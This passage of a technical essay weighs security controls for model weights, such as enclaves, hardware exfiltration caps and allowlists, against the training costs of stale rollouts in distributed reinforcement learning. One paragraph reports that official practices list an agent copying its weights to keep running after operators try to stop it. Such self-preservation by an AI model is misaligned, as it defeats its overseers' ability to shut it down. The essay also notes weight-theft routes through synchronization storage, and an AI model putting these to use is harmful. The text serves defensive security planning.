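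### The draft SL5 standard's answer

Thiergart and colleagues draw the boundary in the same place. Their draft describes a network with no outside connection, which may span several facilities joined by encrypted links. The Weight Enclaves sit inside this network and must contain both training and inference, so a trainer and its rollout workers belong in one enclave. The models run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider network.

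The draft requires each enclave to fit in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and this limit is meant to hold even if all monitoring fails. The draft leaves developers to choose the rate based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that copying the weights would take unacceptably long.

The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and requires other controls where it isn't. To keep the output small, it suggests removing the model's reasoning from answers and combining results before they leave. It also suggests sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out. Systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model can move inside the enclave, but they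 may run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Programmers may not write and run code interactively there, which would slow everyday work on the training system.

Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. A few drives can hold 1,024 GiB, but delivering them takes too long. If a courier brought new weights to a remote rollout fleet once a day and training took five minutes per step, the fleet would fall as many as 288 updates behind. Chen, Cheang and Patel allowed 16 in their experiments. The draft gives a "speculative" example of a different approach, in which sites train separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. It acknowledges that training spread over several locations "may prove infeasible" under these rules.

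They also list as an open question whether long-distance connections can be secured against the most capable states at all, even with several encryptors in series. They ask for evidence and say that it may change the requirement. The answer matters a great deal for rollout fleets. If a dedicated line ran from the trainer's building to a rollout facility, with encryptors at both ends and no other exit, a hijacked trainer could fill the line with weights, but they would arrive only at another protected site, which itself can send out little more than text. The 4.2 hours would then matter much less, because the two buildings would work almost like one enclave. This holds only if nobody can decrypt the traffic, take over the encryptors or redirect the line.

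For a line of this kind, a developer might use data diodes, which are links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes them in its plan for SL5 facilities that run finished models. A diode could bring new weights into a rollout facility without opening a way out along the same line, but generated text would still need its own narrow exit. RAND says that the SL5 facilities can be built today with proven technology, but it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their fixed software and limited connections restrict what they can do. Fixed software suits a rollout fleet badly because the fleet's inference engine changes often.

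### The case for fleets in several regions

Fireworks AI argues against running reinforcement learning in one giant cluster, because only a handful of companies could compete at the frontier if that were required. Cursor trained Composer 2 without such a cluster, and the economic argument is convincing for a company of Cursor's size.

It is less convincing for the largest laboratories, which have the strongest reasons to expect a state-backed attack. The largest published configuration, in the Beam report, uses about 10,500 GPUs for training and inference combined, and one large data centre can hold that many. Closed laboratories may run larger fleets or have filled their biggest sites with other work. For them, the single-facility rule is more likely to delay training and make scheduling less flexible than to prevent training altogether.

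Fireworks treats distance as a problem of speed and cost, not secrecy. The dedicated line described above ends at one known building, whereas a stolen token for the shared storage may work from anywhere on the internet. A single control system manages all the clusters as one pool, which is convenient for the developer, but an attacker who took it over could manage all of them too.

A developer can reduce these risks without giving up remote clusters. Each rollout site can have its own low cap on outgoing data, and the storage can accept connections only from those sites' addresses. Neither measure protects against the staff of the company that owns the machines.

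### Requirements below SL5

Most developers are not yet trying to reach SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders. They address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to be introduced step by step within six to twelve months, a much nearer goal than new accelerators or specially built facilities.

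The SL3 controls adapt NIST SP 800-53, the US government catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. The catalogue's exfiltration control requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences regularly, but sets no limit on outgoing data. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds the hardware cap.

A fleet in several regions could probably reach SL3 more easily than SL5, because criminals are unlikely to break a well-encrypted link between data centres. Insiders are the greater difficulty, because every additional site has administrators and technicians who can reach machines with weights on them. If the site belongs to a supplier, the developer neither hires nor supervises those people, so it would have to make the supplier apply the same controls and check that the supplier does.

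On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict lists of permitted network destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also specifically list copying model weights as a way for an agent to keep operating after its operators try to stop it.

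A list of allowed destinations works well for sandboxes but is weaker for weight synchronization. The storage bucket for updates has to be on the list, so a thief inside the training cluster could upload a copy of the weights there and download it from somewhere else. The gateway would need to check the volume of data as well as its destination, and the bucket would need equally strict rules about who can read from it.

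Laboratories have published little about their own rate limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic's security measures for ASL-3, the third of its safety levels for AI models, include limits on outgoing bandwidth. OpenAI's rules after the July incident call for checks on unusually large transfers, which is monitoring rather than a fixed cap. Neither description covers how the measures apply to weight updates.

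A laboratory with such a cap has three options for a remote rollout fleet. It can exempt the synchronization path, which leaves no limit on the channel that carries the weights. It can raise the cap for all traffic, which weakens it against every other kind of theft. Or it can give synchronization a separate allowance that no other traffic may use, enforced by hardware that counts the bytes. The third option is the safest, but with updates every five minutes, the allowance would still add up to the size of the whole model in 4.2 hours. Unless the deltas were smaller, the laboratory could lower the allowance only by updating the fleet less often.

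## How much can synchronization be slowed before training suffers?

Encrypting an update, checking its signature or passing it through a rate limiter takes time. If the rollout workers stop until the new weights arrive, the whole run gets slower. If they continue with the old weights, the run doesn't slow down, but the rollouts become more stale.

### The time budget for one step

Suppose a training step takes 300 seconds and everything stops during an update. Prime Intellect's fastest update of GLM-5.2 took 3.9 seconds, and its NCCL broadcast took 86.1 seconds.

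| Length of the update | Time added if workers update every step | Time added if workers update every eighth step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 s | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 39 s (ten times slower) | 13% | 1.6% |
| 86.1 s | 29% | 3.6% |

A developer who accepts a 5% slowdown can spend 15 seconds on each update, or two minutes if the workers update only every eighth step.

Overlapping the transfer with generation removes most of this delay. Gao and colleagues measured updates between two clusters joined by Ethernet. Without overlap, an update took 38.6 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 157 seconds for one with 32 billion. When the workers kept generating during the transfer, they lost only 1.4 and 9.6 seconds, respectively. For the larger model, overlap would cut the time lost in a 300-second step from 52% to about 3%.

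The delay then makes the workers' weights staler. If the security checks take ten minutes in the background, the workers use weights two steps older than they otherwise would, and they pause only to load the new ones.

Some checks may not slow training. In Alibaba's production run for Qoder, the trainer spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough rollouts. The system sends out new weights only when the next batch is complete, so the developer could check and encrypt the weights during that wait without making them any staler.

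### Why old rollouts mislead the trainer

The trainer needs data that reflects how the current model behaves. Suppose an older version used method A in half of its attempts at a problem and method B in the other half, while the current model uses A in only a tenth. Half the rollouts in a batch from the older version still use A, so half the trainer's work goes to a method the current model rarely uses.

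Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each rollout's contribution by π/μ, the ratio of new to old probability that *IMPALA* also used. Rollouts with method A get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and those with method B get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. On average, the correction is exact:

Σ μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × g(y) = Σ π(y) × g(y),

where g(y) is what rollout *y* contributes to the gradient.

For long rollouts, however, the weights can become extreme, because a rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the older model did, the rollout's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and it outweighs the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such large weights as one reason stale rollouts make gradients noisier.

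GRPO therefore weights each token separately and usually clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. This reduces the noise but leaves some bias. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) traced a common failure to that bias. When a rollout scores badly, the trainer makes its tokens less likely, and after many updates from the same old data, the current model would almost never write some of them. The text after such a token follows a beginning that the model would almost never produce, but the later tokens can still have ordinary ratios, so the trainer keeps learning from them. In the experiments, ignoring only the very unlikely tokens didn't prevent a collapse, but ignoring the text after them did.

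### How training software limits staleness

Hugging Face found three methods in its survey, and several libraries combine them:

- **Dropping old samples.** PipelineRL labels each rollout with the version that generated it and discards rollouts that are too old.
- **Capping the lag.** The software limits how many rollouts can be waiting or in progress, so generation can't run far ahead of training. AReaL and SkyRL do this.
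- **Importance weighting.** verl and ROLL weight stale tokens by π/μ, usually with a cap. AReaL offers this as an option, with a maximum weight of 5.

Dropping old samples wastes the computing power that produced them and affects some tasks more than others. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model is writing from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Long rollouts become more stale during writing, so a strict age limit may reject samples from harder problems more often. A slow security check makes every rollout staler from the start, which pushes more of the long ones over the limit.

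PipelineRL updates the weights during generation, which reduces the first kind because the end of a long rollout comes from a recent version. Open-instruct, the library behind *Olmo 3*, can do the same. *Olmo 3* reports that its algorithmic and infrastructure improvements together made reinforcement learning four times faster, but it does not isolate the effect of these updates in that figure.

### Most of the speed comes from the first step of lag

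Gao and colleagues compared a synchronous system with one that trains on rollouts from the previous step. The one-step lag increased throughput by a factor of 1.31 to 1.47. They also built their own version of AReaL with a staleness limit of one step, which added another 3–6%. AReaL checks staleness only when a rollout starts, while their system, *ROLLART*, checks every rollout at each iteration and aborts any that have become too old.

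Raising *ROLLART*'s limit from one step to as many as six shortened the average step by a factor of at most 1.22. With a limit of two, a 32-billion-parameter model learned faster at first but took slightly longer to reach the target score. The team therefore chose a limit of one and also used it in the Qoder run.

*DORA* reports that keeping several versions of the model in the fleet raises throughput to as much as 2.12 times that of synchronous training, without slowing learning per step.

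Gains in training speed diminish as the lag grows. When Tian and colleagues raised the maximum lag from 4 to 1,024 updates in an asynchronous run, training time fell from 22.3 to 17.4 hours. A developer who already tolerates a lag of a few updates therefore has little reason, other than security, to accept hundreds more.

### When stale training collapses

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, without special correction for staleness. They varied the learning rate, η, and the number of updates between synchronizations, S.

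| Updates between synchronizations (S) | Learning rates with stable training | Learning rates with a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ and above |
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ (larger model only) | 1 × 10⁻⁷ and above |

The boundary lies at a roughly constant value of S × η, so if the workers receive new weights half as often, the learning rate has to fall by about half. This makes sense because the distance between the trainer's model and the workers' model depends on both the number and the size of the updates.

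A short trial of slower synchronization might miss a problem, because scores could rise before the models collapsed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the models collapsed after 32 updates. At 10⁻⁷ with S = 32, they collapsed after 320.

The rule of proportion is probably more reliable than the threshold. Most settings were run only once, and Song and colleagues advise developers to recalibrate for each model and training setup. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern of collapse times, but it was tested only at S = 16.

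Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest models, need extra care. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) tested two, four and eight updates per batch of rollouts and found that stable training required both clipping and "routing replay", in which the trainer reuses earlier choices of experts instead of recomputing them with the updated model. According to *BAPO* (2025), staleness under GRPO also makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer new approaches to learn from.

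### Final quality at long lags

A run can remain stable and still produce a worse model. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with three algorithms and raised the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16. Average accuracy fell for all three, with or without the paper's proposed correction.

Tian and colleagues tested much longer lags and got better results. They trained five models for 4,096 updates each. The standard runs generated new rollouts with new weights every four updates, while the others did so every 1,024 updates, or four times in the whole run. The corrected version allows a wider range of ratios and ignores a low-scoring rollout once it contains a token that the current model would almost never write.

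| Model | New weights every 4 updates | Every 1,024 updates, standard GRPO | Every 1,024 updates, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

Without the correction, the long lag lowered average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by between 4 and 9 percentage points. Four models did at least as well with the correction as in standard training, and the largest lost about 2 points. M2PO, an existing method that limits extreme importance weights, also stayed within 2 points of the standard result on every model. In a test on programming problems, the corrected version scored 38.6% in less than half the time standard GRPO took to score 39.3%.

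This is the best evidence that synchronization can be rare, but it has weaknesses. Tian and colleagues evaluated each model every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the same test problems, which can hide a later decline. The models were small, the rollouts had at most about 8,000 tokens, and none of the tasks required long sequences of tool use.

Tian and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Song and colleagues. Uncorrected GRPO collapsed in Song and colleagues' runs with eight updates between synchronizations, but in Tian and colleagues' runs it learned less without collapsing at 1,024. The models, data and settings differed, so developers have to measure the safe lag for each run rather than take it from a published study.

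### How long a check can take

Each lag limit corresponds to a maximum delay. The table assumes one update per 300-second step.

| Maximum lag | Longest possible delay | Where developers or researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | Alibaba's Qoder run and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super |
| 8 | 40 minutes | open-instruct's production setting, according to Hugging Face |
| 16 | 80 minutes | Experiments by Chen, Cheang and Patel |
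| 1,024 | 85 hours | Small-model experiments by Tian and colleagues |

Security checks can use only part of this time, because generation and waiting also add to the lag. A lag limit of eight still leaves several minutes for encryption, signing and inspection. Human approval of every update would require a long lag and staff available around the clock.

### Three ways to reduce exposure

**Fewer updates** reduce the data that a rate limit has to allow. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the weights were unchanged after eight steps, so one delta covering eight steps contains less than 2% of them. A link that carries 2% of the model every 40 minutes would take 33 hours to carry all of it, compared with about eight hours for a link that carries 1% every five minutes. However, the copies of the model used for rollouts are just as exposed as before, and they are only slightly older.

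**Fewer replicas** mean fewer copies of the weights and fewer machines to protect. With the GLM-5.2 layout, going from ten replicas to five would reduce the number of machines with weights from 48 to 28. If generation is the bottleneck, though, the run would take up to twice as long.

More efficient generation can make up for some of this. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept training synchronous but increased rollout throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 for a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s. When the GPUs had spare capacity, it predicted upcoming tokens from earlier rollouts and had the model check several at once. When they were busy, it sent each request to a replica that had already processed most of its text. With the same gains on GLM-5.2, seven or eight replicas could do the work of ten. Synchronous training also avoids a bias that Xu and colleagues attribute to asynchronous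 systems, where short rollouts finish first and fill the early batches.

**Colocated training** removes the separate fleet and the network path to it, but GPUs sit idle while the last rollouts finish or tools respond. In a synchronous test on a software-engineering task, Gao and colleagues found that starting the environments took 15% of the average 366-second step.

Alternating generation and training, rather than running them side by side, can add little time when synchronization is rare and the model uses no tools. On the same four GPUs, Tian and colleagues' corrected method took 18.1 hours when the two alternated and 17.4 hours when they ran side by side, with nearly the same accuracy. The throughput gains that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that alternating slows training much more with long agentic rollouts on a large cluster.

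Colocation also has a security drawback because it puts the inference engine on the same machines as the trainer. The engine processes text from sandboxes and has had many known flaws. An attacker who takes over one of these machines may find the full-precision weights and the optimizer state, which an ordinary rollout worker does not hold.

| Option | What it reduces | What remains exposed | Main cost |
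|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer updates | Traffic that a rate limit must allow | Every rollout copy | More staleness |
| Fewer replicas | Copies and machines | The remaining copies and the path to them | Slower generation |
| Colocated training | The separate fleet and its network path | Engine and trainer on the same machines | No overlap between generation and training |

A developer can combine these options. For a model that needs the strongest protection, the most promising combination seems to be colocated training with rare synchronization, if it also works for large models and agentic tasks.

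### Would one delivery a day be enough?

With 300-second steps, daily delivery leaves a rollout fleet up to 288 steps behind, not counting transport time. If copying, transporting and loading the drives takes six hours, the weights are 72 steps old when they arrive and almost 360 steps old just before the next delivery.

Measured in updates, this is within the range Tian and colleagues tested. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.3% with new weights every 512 updates, the same as with standard training. But they note that GRPO commonly makes four updates from each batch. At that rate, a day contains 1,152 updates, slightly more than in their main experiments. Accuracy fell to 46.1% with 2,048 updates between synchronizations and to 45.7% when all 4,096 updates used rollouts from the original model.

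Without such corrections, daily delivery looks impractical. Under Song and colleagues' rule, synchronizing once a day, or every 288 updates, instead of every 32 would require cutting the learning rate to about a ninth. The model could then learn only about as much in a day as it otherwise would in 32 updates. Their long stable runs lasted about 1,400 updates, or 44 synchronizations, so the same amount of learning would take 44 days instead of about five.

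If each training step takes longer, weights synchronized once a day lag by fewer steps. The longest iteration in Alibaba's run took 1.5 hours. At that pace, daily synchronization would mean a lag of 16 steps, which Chen, Cheang and Patel allowed in their runs. A developer could also make fewer updates by using larger batches, but the model may then learn less from the same data. When Tian and colleagues trained on a fixed set of rollouts, making the batches eight times larger reduced accuracy from 44.2% to 41.9%.

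Daily delivery of weights to a rollout fleet is therefore within the tested lags for small models on short tasks, but far beyond the lags reported for large production runs. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues instead describes a daily exchange of gradients. Each site could have its own trainer and rollout workers, so its rollouts could stay fresh. The difficulty would be combining the work of trainers whose models had drifted apart for a day. The staleness experiments did not test this because they all measured rollouts lagging behind a single trainer, so the draft is right to call the idea speculative.
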